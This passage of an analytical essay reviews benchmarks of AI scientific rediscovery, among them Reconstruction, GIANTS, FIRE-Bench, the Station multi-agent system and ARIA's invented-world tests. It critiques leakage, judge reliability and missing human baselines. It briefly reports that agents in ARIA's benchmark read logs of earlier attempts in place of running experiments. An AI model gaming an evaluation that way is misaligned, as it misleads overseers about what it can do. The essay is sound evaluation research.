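A convincing version of the experiment would start with a much stronger model. Better transcription would help, but modern AI scanners sometimes insert modern facts into old pages, so Levine and colleagues are developing a scanning system for historical text. Adding German and French texts would fill the most obvious gap in the physics sources. Developers could also train the model's reasoning with math problems whose solutions a computer can check. Algebra proofs contain little information about what happened after 1911, so this might improve the model's reasoning without teaching it the later discoveries, though nobody has shown that it would be enough to reach them.

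The test would also need controls. One, based on Talkie's twin, would be a second model trained in the same way but with texts that explain the discovery. If that model can't state and apply general relativity either, the vintage model's failure shows only that models of that size are too weak. Another control would be to include puzzles that led to no discovery. In 1903, for example, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which turned out not to exist. Such cases would help identify a model that is right about Mercury only because it proposes new physics for every anomaly.

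Anyone with the training to write the prompts already knows the answer and might hint at it, but the testers could take the prompts from the period. In a lecture in 1900, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics, one about motion through the ether and the other about how heat energy is shared out. A model given that lecture would receive the same hints as Kelvin's audience. The testers should also publish every answer, or at least say how many they collected, so readers can tell a discovery from one lucky phrase among thousands.

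One discovery is too few to test a model on. By the usual statistical standard, a single failure is compatible with any chance of success up to 95%. If a model failed at twenty separate discoveries, we could be fairly confident that its average chance was below about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). The test should include both multiples, which two or more people made independently, and discoveries that only one person is known to have made. If ripeness matters as much for machines as it seems to for people, the model should do better on the multiples.

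The most informative experiment would be to train the same model on text up to 1895, 1900, 1905 and so on, and see when it begins to find special relativity. A sudden improvement after 1904 would suggest that Lorentz's equations were the missing ingredient, which testers could check by retraining the model without his paper and everything that discusses it. Historians can't get this kind of evidence, because they can't rerun 1905 without Lorentz. The experiment would, however, require training a large model many times.

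As a cheaper alternative that doesn't need old texts, Shalyt and colleagues suggest placing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws and seeing whether they can find a simple theory of how each world works. Researchers can use the strongest current models for this, since no book describes the laws. If the models succeed there and in historical tests but don't find comparable theories of the real world, Shalyt and colleagues think that would be an important result, because it might mean that physics has few simple, testable theories left to find.

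Artificial worlds can leak information too. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) built a benchmark set in such a world and found in early runs that agents sometimes looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. Researchers can fix that by hiding the logs, but they can't easily give an artificial world an equivalent of the physics literature of 1905, with its half-right theories and its well-argued case for the ether.

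## How often do models recover the idea of a hidden paper?

Vintage models are still too weak to show much about discovery, so most rediscovery tests use current models and recent papers. Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, ran one on 643 papers, giving the models only the earlier work that each paper cites. The test goes like this:

1. The researchers collected papers from six fields. The machine learning papers were talks at ICML 2026, a leading conference, and the rest came from the Nature journals for astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics.
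2. For each paper, they kept only the references published before it and labelled them with anonymous numbers. The model saw each reference's title and abstract.
3. The model proposed five distinct ideas in a single reply and named the references that supported each one.
4. A different model acted as judge. It compared each proposal with the hidden paper's title and abstract and decided whether the two had "the same core research idea". Sharing a topic or a few keywords was not enough.

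The match rate is the share of proposals that the judges accept. Success at five is the share of papers for which the judges accept at least one of the five proposals.

Chen and colleagues also tested a team of the four models with the highest match rates. Each model wrote five proposals, the others criticised them, and each model could then revise its own. The four models' first proposals then competed in a tournament, as did their second proposals, and so on. The same models voted, without seeing the hidden paper, for whichever proposal better fitted the idea that the reference list seemed to imply. The five winners became the team's proposals.

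| Match rate, averaged over six fields | All 643 papers | 407 papers public by 22 March 2026 | 236 newer papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 12.8% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 10.0% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 9.3% | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8.9% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.3% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 5.9% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
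| Team of the top four | 36.0% | 39.6% | 31.1% |

The single models' match rates in individual fields ranged from 3.4% to 15.0%. All seven models and the team had their lowest match rates in machine learning, where the team scored 22.9%, compared with 41.6% in medicine.

### More hits on the same papers

The team's match rate was about 2.4 times that of the best single model, but the team recovered only slightly more papers. Its success at five was 57.1%, compared with 55.1% for the best single model in each field.

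We can check how odd this is with the formula for repeated tries. With all the papers pooled, the team's match rate was 35.6%. If those hits were spread evenly and independently over the papers, the team would have recovered

1 − (1 − 0.356)⁵ ≈ 89%

of them. The same calculation for the best single model, with a pooled match rate of 14.6%, gives 55%, which is almost exactly what it achieved. The 89% is a little too high as a yardstick, because judges skipped any proposal that their own model had written, so each judge saw about four of the team's five. Allowing for this brings the expected figure down to about 80%, still far above 57.1%.

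So the team's extra matches were mostly on papers that a single model would already have matched at least once. On papers with at least one match, about three in five of the team's proposals matched, compared with about one in four of the single model's. More than 40% of the papers still had no matching proposal.

One explanation is that these models can recover the ideas of only some papers, however many times they try. Suppose each proposal has a 60% chance of matching on three-fifths of the papers and no chance on the rest. The match rate would be 36%, and the chance of at least one match in five tries would be 59%, which is close to what the team achieved.

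The tournament could also produce this pattern. In all five contests, voters looked for the idea that the references best implied, so they may have picked five versions of the same idea. Several proposals would then match if that idea was right, and none would if it was wrong. The team had a higher match rate than the best of the four models for each paper on 343 papers and a lower one on 160, so the tournament also discarded some good guesses. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know for how many papers at least one of the 20 original proposals matched.

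Different models also seem to miss the same kinds of ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier papers closely related to each of 11,683 published ideas in machine learning and the natural sciences. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the published ones. People replaced one part of an existing method much more often than the models did. On a scale where 1 means identical, two models' ideas for the same paper had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other, and of 0.72 and 0.78 to the published idea. That comparison used two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but all nine models in the main comparison favored connecting separate lines of work, so a team of such models would tend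 to agree on the same wrong idea.

It is less clear why the team's match rate rose so much. Picking one of the four models' original proposals at random in each contest would have given a match rate of about 12.6%. Picking the best one each time, with knowledge of the judges' verdicts, would have given 30.8%. The team beat that, so it can't have gained only by choosing well among the original proposals. The revisions may have improved the proposals, but they also roughly doubled the average length, from 56 words to 114, and a longer proposal gives a judge more to match. Chen and colleagues accept that length could explain part of the gain, and they plan to test a single model that also chooses from 20 proposals.

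### Had the models already read the papers?

Chen and colleagues illustrate a successful match with the study "How much do language models memorize?" The study measured a model's storage capacity by removing everything the model could learn as a general pattern. Kimi K3 proposed doing this by training models on random sequences, and every judge accepted the proposal. But the study had been public as a preprint since May 2025, about ten months before Kimi K3's estimated knowledge cutoff. Kimi K3 may have worked the idea out from the references or seen the paper in training.

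The 236 newer papers are a better test because they first became public after 22 March 2026, the latest cutoff of any of the seven models. That date is an estimate because the cutoffs of four models were unknown. For those four, Chen and colleagues subtracted 116 days from the release date, the shortest gap between cutoff and release among the other three. The team of models still matched 31.1% on the newer papers, so memory can't be the main reason for its success.

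Every model did worse on the newer papers, with match rates falling by an average of 2.7 percentage points across the seven models. Most of that fall probably comes from differences between the two sets of papers, such as the mix of subjects, rather than from models remembering the older papers. With a cutoff of January 2025, Gemini could have read at most 33 of the 407 older papers and none of the newer ones, yet its match rate still fell by two points, from 9.8% to 7.8%. The team's larger fall of 8.5 points is harder to interpret. It was nearly 16 points in chemistry and zero in medicine, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of memorisation because the two groups contain different papers.

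### How much the starting material gives away

The strongest objection to the match rates is that researchers chose each hidden paper's references after they had the idea. A reference list with papers on both Raynaud's syndrome and fish oil would have revealed most of Swanson's hypothesis, since the hard part was thinking to combine them. A list also tends to include the same research group's earlier papers, which may contain half the answer, as the 2023 phage paper did for Google's co-scientist.

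Earlier tests gave models background material and "inspirations" that somebody had picked with the answer in mind. Chen and colleagues instead supplied every reference that had a usable date and abstract. This mixes the most revealing references with dozens of routine citations, but the list still shows the model which topics belong together.

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a more generous version of the test. A model read each of about 17,000 papers and named two earlier ones, the "parents", whose ideas the paper combined. Another model then had to predict the resulting insight from summaries of the two parents. The hidden answer was the first model's explanation of why the parents belonged together, rewritten to stand alone, and was not necessarily the later paper's main idea. So the testers chose the parents to fit the answer and also defined the answer in terms of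 the parents.

Even with this much help, the models did not do very well. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 10 for similarity to the hidden insight, where 5 or 6 means partial overlap with at least one core mechanism missing or a mismatch in assumptions, and 7 or 8 means a strong match. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.43 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 4.75. He-Yueya and colleagues then had the small model write eight predictions for each pair of parents and trained it to favour those a judge scored as most similar to the real insight. The trained model, GIANTS-4B, averaged 5.97.

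GIANTS-4B's average score is still below a strong match, but its improvement suggests that the larger models score low partly because of what they were trained to write. GIANTS-4B was trained only on papers about language processing, yet it also improved in physics, economics and biology. It may have learned how one paper typically follows from two others, or what kind of statement the judge scored highly. The whole gain is unlikely to come from fitting one judge's scoring, because the final test used a different judge model from the one used in training, and two PhD students who rated a small sample also found GIANTS-4B's predictions closer to the real insights.

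He-Yueya and colleagues deliberately supplied the parent papers. They divide discovery into finding the right earlier papers and combining them, and they wanted to test only the combining. That is a reasonable way to study combination, but finding the papers may be just as hard. *SciPaths* (2026) tested whether models can work out what a future result would depend on. Models became much better at finding the relevant earlier papers once they were told which building blocks to look for. *PreScience* (2026), a forecasting benchmark built from 98,000 AI papers, also treats choosing earlier work as a separate prediction task.

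Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, found a way to put a number on hints. The model being tested starts with no reference list at all. It writes multiple-choice questions about the hidden idea, such as which field it belongs to, and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which has read a summary of the hidden paper, picks the right answers. An answer to which the first model gave probability p costs

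−log₂ p

bits, so being told something it thought had a one in eight chance costs three bits. The questions continue until the model can state the idea well enough for a judge to accept it. Wen and colleagues prove that if the hints cost K bits on average, the same model would produce the idea without any hints at least a fraction 2⁻ᴷ of the time.

On 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits, and a combination of three models needed 55.8. A 13.3% chance of a match corresponds to only 2.9 bits. The 69.9 and 2.9 figures come from different papers and judges, and better questions could lower the 69.9, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much a reference list helps. But picking the right topic at random from the 3,035 in the taxonomy that Wen and colleagues used would alone take 11.6 bits, and a reference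 list gives the model the topic and probably much more. A match rate from *Reconstruction* is therefore the chance of finding an idea after somebody has narrowed the search to the right small area of the literature.

### When a different good idea counts as a miss

A proposal can fail to match the hidden paper because it is a bad idea or because it is a good but different one. One of the hidden physics papers tracked how a magnon condensate, a cloud of magnetic waves that behave as one quantum object, acquires a single overall phase. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed making two such condensates, letting them overlap and looking for interference. All the judges correctly decided that this didn't match, since it is a different experiment, but it might still be worth doing.

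*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,214 papers accepted by ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference. One model turned each abstract into a statement of the problem with the solution removed. A second model, without references or internet access, proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism. Judges then scored separately whether the solution was feasible and complete and whether it matched the published one. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 70–79% of the problems, depending on the set-up, but rediscovered the published solution on only 14–19%.

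The problem statements sometimes contain hints too. In one rediscovery, the model had to design a memory system for hierarchical data, "given that Euclidean representations distort deep tree-like structures". The published answer was hyperbolic space, a well-known non-Euclidean geometry that suits trees. Both models that tried the problem proposed it, but the wording had already ruled out Euclidean space, the obvious alternative.

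The misses reveal more about what the models lack. In one, the problem was how to speed up an AI agent that has to wait for each action to finish before starting the next. The published solution borrowed a technique from computer processors, which guess the next step, start it early, and discard the work if the guess was wrong. The models instead suggested storing earlier results and compiling the agent's instructions to run locally. Mishra and colleagues think that models work well with a field's familiar methods but often fail to carry over an idea from another field. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found instead that models propose connections too often, but their models were given the papers to connect, whereas the models in *AInstein* had to come up with the other field unprompted.

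Mishra and colleagues take the gap between success and rediscovery as evidence of genuine problem-solving rather than recall. Problem-solving is a plausible explanation for some problems, but the gap doesn't rule out recall, because a model can answer a new problem by recalling a standard textbook method. The success rate is also based on written proposals that nobody carried out.

Experts disagree about whether the models' alternative solutions are better than the published ones. In a blind study, 20 AI researchers compared the two for problems from the following year's conference. Excluding ties, they thought the model's solution solved the problem better 73.5% of the time and was more original 65.2% of the time. But Mishra and colleagues also judged a smaller blind tournament themselves, in which the published solutions won 17 of 18 comparisons.

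*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) required models to choose the problem as well as the solution, and they did worse. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computer science, using literature up to the end of 2025. *IdeaTaste* compared these proposals with papers published in 2026. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source rated the models' proposals below real papers, especially on their chance of success. The proposals that resembled no real paper got the lowest ratings. This suggests that a proposal that matches no real paper is more often a weak idea than an overlooked good one, although reviewers may also prefer familiar ideas. Zhong and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the initial advantage of model ideas narrowed once people carried them out.

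Counting a match with any later paper is fairer to alternative ideas. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) did this with 200 ideas from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 27,589 AI papers from June 2023 to December 2025. When the model could search earlier literature, 81% of its ideas matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% when it could not. These rates are much higher than in *Reconstruction* because each idea had thousands of chances to match and the comparison was looser. A program scored how similar the texts were, and almost all pairs scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Jiang set the threshold for a match at 0.96, but at 0.93 nearly every idea would have matched a paper.

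*HindSight* also has a flaw in its dates. The model's knowledge cutoff was December 2023, six months after the first papers it was supposed to predict, so it could have been trained on papers from those six months. Jiang describes the gap as a safety margin, but a safety margin would require the cutoff to come before the papers. One of the showcase matches is IP-Adapter, a method for guiding image generators with pictures, which was public by August 2023. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable than the match rates, because both versions used the same model.

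Jiang's most useful finding is that, among the ideas from the version with literature search, those a model judge rated as more novel tended to score lower against later papers (rank correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that model judges overrate grand but vague ideas. Like the test of the alien system, *HindSight* gives no credit for an original idea that nobody published within its time limit, here 30 months. Jiang accepts this bias towards conformity in exchange for an objective test. Wen and colleagues similarly warn that a poor score for one particular idea on their measure doesn't mean the model can't produce good ideas on its own.

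### How reliable are the judges?

All these figures depend on how a judge decides whether two ideas are the same. In *Reconstruction*, the judges disagreed much more about the team's proposals than about those of single models. For astronomy, the team's match rate was 36.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points between judges. Claude and GPT accepted more proposals than Kimi and GLM. Chen and colleagues think the judges disagreed more about the team's proposals because these were stronger and more specific, while most of the single models' proposals were clear misses. That may be right, but they had not yet compared the judges' decisions with people's, so we can't tell whether the lenient or the strict judges were closer to an expert's view.

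Even a small rate of false matches could substantially inflate success at five. If a judge wrongly accepted one bad proposal in twenty, a model with no correct ideas would still appear to recover 23% of the papers (1 − 0.95⁵). The judges' error rate could be measured simply by having them compare each proposal with a different paper from the same field, where any match is almost certainly an error. This would show how much of the 55.1% could be due to false matches.

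He-Yueya and colleagues checked their judge by having two computer science PhD students score 60 predictions. The rank correlation between the students' average scores and the judge's was 0.76. This is reasonably good evidence that the judge can rank predictions, but it doesn't show that the judge and the students would use the same threshold for a match, and two computer scientists can't establish how reliable the judge is in biology or economics.

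People also find these judgements hard. When experts in the study by Mishra and colleagues compared the same pairs of solutions, their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.16 on which solution solved the problem better. Automated judges also disagreed. Switching from one judge model to another moved the best model's success rate from 74% to 84%, but its rediscovery rate stayed at 18–19%. It may be easier to agree on whether two ideas are the same than on whether an idea is any good, which favours rediscovery tests.

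### What would people score?

None of these studies gave human researchers the same task. In *Reconstruction*, the natural baseline would be a specialist who has not seen the hidden paper, reads the same reference list and writes five guesses. A model's score of 13.3% would be impressive if specialists matched 5% of the time, but poor if they matched 50% of the time. Without that comparison, we can't conclude that a model with a low match rate did badly. The researchers who wrote the hidden papers are not a fair baseline, because they score 100% by definition.

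Zhong and colleagues provide the closest thing to a human baseline by measuring how often people's papers match one another. They divided each idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A judge compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar other papers from that year and recorded which parts they shared. Parts that papers rarely share counted for more in the score. Average scores ranged from 11% to 14% across areas. When compared with the same papers, the models' proposals reached only about 18% of this human level on average, and no group of proposals reached half of it. The models did somewhat better at choosing what to cite, reaching 26% of the human level.

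Producing up to 17 times more proposals still left the models well below the human level, and the gains levelled off. This fits the pattern in *Reconstruction*, where models got more hits without recovering many more papers. Exposure to the papers during training doesn't seem to have helped much either, since the models trained before 2026 matched more ideas than later models whose training data might have included the papers.

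This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. People writing in 2026 could read each other's new preprints, talk at conferences and react to the same events, while the models had only the literature up to the end of 2025. Some of the human matches therefore came from communication, which also makes many historical multiples hard to interpret. The comparison is also between whole groups, so it doesn't show how well one researcher would do with one reference list.

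The human score is quite low. Even people working in the same field in the same year, who can read the same literature and talk to each other, mostly pursue different ideas, as the low rates of independent discovery in ordinary research suggest. A model that chose its ideas exactly as people do would still miss most of the ideas in any given hidden paper.

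## Can agents that run their own experiments reach hidden findings?

A model that works only from a reference list can propose an idea but can't test it. An agent with a computer and some data can test a hypothesis, drop it if it fails, and follow up unexpected results, so data can make up for gaps in the literature. Scoring is also a little fairer, because a question about how something behaves usually has one right answer. An agent that gives a different answer is therefore more likely to be wrong than a model that proposes a different idea.

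### Turning a paper into a question

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *FIRE-Bench*, a test of this kind, from 30 papers on how language models behave. They used a language model to map each paper as a tree, with the broadest question at the top, narrower questions below it, and individual experiments at the bottom. They then picked one main experiment from each tree and gave the agent the question directly above it, the data and the measure of success, but not the experiment's design or result.

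One task comes from "Lost in the Middle", a paper about models answering questions from a long set of documents. The agent had to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document appears. The paper reports a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the document is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

To score a run, a language model split the agent's conclusion and the published finding into single claims and compared them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the published finding, and recall is the share of the published claims that the agent found. The two combine into

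F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a paper makes three claims and an agent makes four, two of which match the paper's, the agent's precision is 50%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 57%.

The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged an F1 of 46.7 out of 100. Codex with GPT-5 averaged 41.9, and the open-source agent OpenHands, also with GPT-5, averaged 37.9. Results varied a lot between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

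Most errors came from planning the experiment or drawing conclusions, rather than from writing and running code. For example, one paper tested whether a patient's race biases a model's medical predictions. The researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, and two of them scored zero.

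An agent might also reach a valid conclusion that the paper missed, but this seems rare. Wang and colleagues classed only 4.5% to 10.9% of the unmatched claims as plausible alternatives. Between 76% and 95% either contradicted the published finding or were unrelated to the question.

*TruthInsightBench* (2026), which scores agents on the evidence for their own claims instead of on how well they match a hidden paper, also identifies scientific judgement rather than execution as the bottleneck. But execution is still a problem in some fields. On a test by the company Edison Scientific, in which agents analyse the raw data behind published biology papers, the best average score in October 2026 was 0.523 out of 1.

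### Higher scores and newer models

The FIRE-Bench agents mostly ran in August 2025, on models that are now well behind the best. *PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on 12 of the tasks, but its agents also used GPT-5. A single run averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. AutoResearch, a system that made an average of 27 attempts per task, reached 0.70. The PrimeScientist system, which chooses between competing research plans, reached 0.77 with about 13 attempts.

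These scores are poor evidence that the agents could make the discoveries unaided, because information about the hidden findings leaked into the search. After each attempt, a program compared the agent's conclusions with the published ones and returned the F1 score, which the system used to decide what to try next.

The scores reported for both systems also come from their best attempts, and the best of many attempts can look good by luck alone. In FIRE-Bench, the scores from repeated runs of OpenHands with GPT-5 typically had a standard deviation of more than 60% of their average. If attempts averaging 0.31 vary that much and follow a bell curve, the best of 27 would score about 0.69. Picking the best attempt requires knowing the right answer, so a scientist working on an open question couldn't tell which of 27 conflicting conclusions to publish.

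*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on newer models. It tests agents on 26 partly solved problems, chosen with scientists, in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics. Each agent got some puzzling observations, a way to run experiments on a computer, and four hours. It could search the web, but not for the papers behind the problem. It then had to submit an explanation and a program that used the explanation to make predictions.

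The programs from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 47.4% for accuracy on new data, almost the same as the 48.8% for scientists' solutions. But their explanations supported only 29.4% and 42.4% of the insights on the experts' list, compared with 69.7% for the scientists' solutions. The transformer that predicted orbits without learning a law of gravity showed a similar gap between prediction and understanding.

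The comparison favours people somewhat, because the list drew partly on insights from human work and the scientists had no four-hour limit. But the judges could run extra experiments to see what followed from an agent's explanation. When they could use only what Claude Fable 5.1 had submitted, its score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%.

### Six agents and three hidden papers

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tests Station, a simulated research community of six agents. Three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. The agents choose their own directions, request experiments from a coding assistant, message each other, and publish papers in an internal archive. A run lasts 300 rounds, and each agent acts once per round. At the end, another agent combines the findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

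Du and Chung took the main research questions from three papers chosen for talks at the ICLR conference in 2025 and 2026. They withheld the results from the agents and turned off web access. Before any runs, they split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. They counted a part as recovered only if an agent's report stated it and gave evidence for it. An author of one paper graded six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the automated grader on 64 of 66 judgements.

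They compared Station with two other systems. In Codex Multiagent-v2, a lead agent hands out work to other agents. AI Scientist-v2 develops a branching tree of experiments. They ran it separately with each of Station's three models. Both systems got at least as much experiment time as Station did on average.

| Share of findings recovered | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
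| Planning in a game-playing program | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Low-rank structure in language model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The planning paper studied a program that had learned to solve a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error. Station recovered 99% of the parts about how the program represents its future moves, but only about 60% of the parts about how it builds plans and how researchers can change those plans. Station missed the finding that the program plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

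The low-rank paper showed that a few underlying patterns account for much of the variation in a language model's outputs, so its output for one prompt can be approximated from its outputs for others. Station recovered every part that established these patterns but only 18.5% of the parts about using them for prediction or generation.

The memory paper was the hardest. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and must store what they will need later. Station recovered only 7.4% of the parts about how some of these networks suddenly discard old information. Its agents often tried to improve the networks' memory instead, which was easier because they had a score to work with. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best.

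More time did little to fix this. Station recovered an average of 61.2% of the findings in the first 100 rounds, and the next 200 rounds added only 1.5 percentage points. The agents' other proposals were mostly less interesting than the planning paper's findings. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

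### Could the models have remembered the papers?

The models' knowledge cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026, so some models' training data may include the planning paper, which came out in April 2025. Some may also include the two 2026 papers, because ICLR puts submissions online the autumn before the conference.

Du and Chung reply that the other systems used the same models and recovered little, and that asking the models directly did not recover most of the findings either. This is good evidence that the models couldn't just recite the papers, but it doesn't rule out some help from memory. A model that partly remembers a paper might be slightly more likely to look in the right place, and Station gave six agents hundreds of rounds to do so. Station's best result was on the oldest paper, though this means little with only three papers. Chung is also an author of that paper, so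 someone who knew the answer helped set the task. Du and Chung have published the list of findings and the agents' reports, so others can check for hints.

FIRE-Bench also doesn't settle whether agents' scores depend on remembering the papers. On hard tasks, OpenHands with GPT-5 scored 22.6 on papers from before the model's cutoff and 31.0 on later ones, the opposite of what memory would produce. On medium tasks, it scored 44.5 on the earlier papers and 23.1 on the later ones. Each group contained only five to seven papers.

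A more convincing check uses findings newer than the models. Du and Chung set Station two questions without a hidden paper and compared its findings with human papers released after the models' training cutoffs. One question was about subliminal learning. For example, if a model that prefers cats writes sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers can come to prefer cats too. The agents found that this effect first grows and then shrinks as the "rank" of the training method increases. A higher rank lets training change the model in more ways. Human researchers independently reported the same pattern.

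But later work found that the pattern disappears with enough training data and a learning rate tuned for each rank. The agents and the researchers had apparently both found a feature of their experimental set-up rather than a general fact about subliminal learning. A match with a human paper is therefore evidence that agents can reach the same conclusions as researchers, but not that those conclusions are right.

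The agents also found a result that Du and Chung believe is new. At a high rank, where the preference normally failed to transfer, they restored the transfer by training only the early layers of the second model. That model then chose cats 30.2% of the time, compared with 4.4% when they trained every layer, and the same method worked for four other animals.

The other open question was how to stop models from misdescribing images. The agents halved the output of one component in the last two layers of a model, and its correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. A paper written by humans in the same period made a similar change. On 1,000 new examples, the agents' gain for the same model shrank to 0.8 percentage points, although one other model gained 12.7 points.

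People picked these findings out of the reports because they looked promising, and Station ran only once on each question. The matches show that Station can reach a new finding, but not how often it does.

### How much depends on the way the agents are organised?

On the planning task, Station scored more than 56 percentage points above systems that ran on the same models. After 100 rounds, it had produced about as much text as Codex Multiagent-v2 did in a whole run but had recovered 72.4% of the findings, compared with 6.1% for Codex Multiagent-v2, so the amount of text doesn't explain the gap.

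This may be partly because one bad decision can derail a system with only one plan. Du and Chung found that the other systems often chose the wrong thing to look for early on, which spoiled the later experiments that depended on that choice. If six agents choose independently and each has a 50% chance of a bad start, all six will start badly less than 2% of the time.

Using models from different companies may add less independence than expected. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models of 2025 tended to succeed and fail on the same kinds of research question, and often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest ones. But Station's agents also have different roles, notes and histories, which could lead even two copies of one model in different directions.

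Station has two rules to stop agents from abandoning hard questions. A supervising agent holds the others to their chosen direction for at least 60 rounds, and every 50 rounds each agent must review its own work as an outside expert would. When Du and Chung removed both rules, the score on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The biggest losses were among the findings that build on earlier results. The average project also shortened from 67.0 rounds to 55.5. We can't tell which rule mattered more, because Du and Chung removed them together.

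Even without these rules, Station scored three times as high as the best comparison system, so most of its lead must have another cause. Du and Chung don't attribute the lead to the agents' independence, because the systems also differ in how they combine models and carry out research. The systems also had different instructions for their final reports. Codex Multiagent-v2 was told to produce a "bounded empirical claim" and narrow any conclusion that met a serious objection, while Station's report-writer was told to avoid unnecessary caveats. Graders can credit only what is in a report, so a report with stronger claims could score higher from the same experiments.

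More elaborate set-ups don't always help agents. The UK funding agency ARIA had agents mix 40 compounds to make the best possible material, with 50 runs for each model and set-up. ARIA found "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from letting agents write their own programs or keep notes on strategy, and some agents got stuck debugging for long periods.

### Worlds with unknown laws

ARIA's Albert Benchmark prevents agents from relying on memorized answers by using five invented worlds, based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five rules, which ARIA keeps secret so that they don't end up in training text. The agent has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to work out the rules.

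GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, genetics or physics. ARIA scored generously, counting the best of three runs and not penalising wrong rules. Even so, the models discovered rules they can't have read about, and ARIA reports that scores had risen significantly in the previous six months.

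*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard in 22 worlds of moving particles. To pass, an agent had to predict the particles' paths with less than 10% error and give a nearly complete explanation of the law. The strongest of 11 models passed in about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed when they had to infer something they couldn't see, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension.

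### How much of the discovery is in the question?

The question in the "Lost in the Middle" task already includes the idea that position might matter. That makes the experiment fairly obvious, and the best agent scored 91.7. If a researcher thinks five answers are equally likely (accuracy rises, falls, stays level, peaks in the middle or dips there), learning the right one provides only about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) of information, by the measure Wen and colleagues used for hints. Thinking of position would probably have required far more information.

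The results from Station fit this. Its question about language models was whether their outputs have low-rank structure that can support prediction or generation. Every system recovered at least 86% of the parts that establish such a structure. The question didn't mention whether the same relationships hold in new settings, and the comparison systems recovered less than 15% of the parts about that. However, no system recovered a fifth of the parts about prediction and generation, which the question mentioned, so a hint in the question isn't enough when the work that follows is hard.

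When Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the experts' list of insight questions in advance, the contribution of insights to its overall score rose by 32.5 percentage points on one problem and 15.8 on another. When they only told it that a good explanation should be useful for future research as well as accurate, the gains were 10.0 and 7.9 points. *CIPHER* (2026) also reports that agents find it harder to uncover hidden insights in data sets without guiding questions.

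In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put agents in a simulated room where they could throw balls, move boxes and build tools. One law of physics was different, but the researchers didn't tell the agents this or give them any question to investigate. A discovery counted only if the agent's report stated the law correctly and supported every claim with experiments. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and 11 other models never did. Claude Opus 5 also named the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of these counted because it never supported its whole report well enough.

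Yang and colleagues then told GPT-6 Astra to look for laws, warned it that they might be unusual, and gave it a clue about each scene. It succeeded in 12 of 42 runs (28.6%), up from 7. The difference is small enough to be chance, although it is in the same direction as the other results. Allowing five times as many turns didn't help, because the model still stopped after about 40.

In one scene, a force pushed a red ball north but paused for a while whenever the agent pushed or threw something. GPT-6 Astra noticed the ball starting to move on its own, put off the collision test it had planned, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash also saw the ball start moving but carried on with its planned tests.

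## Have separate AI systems independently made the same new discovery?

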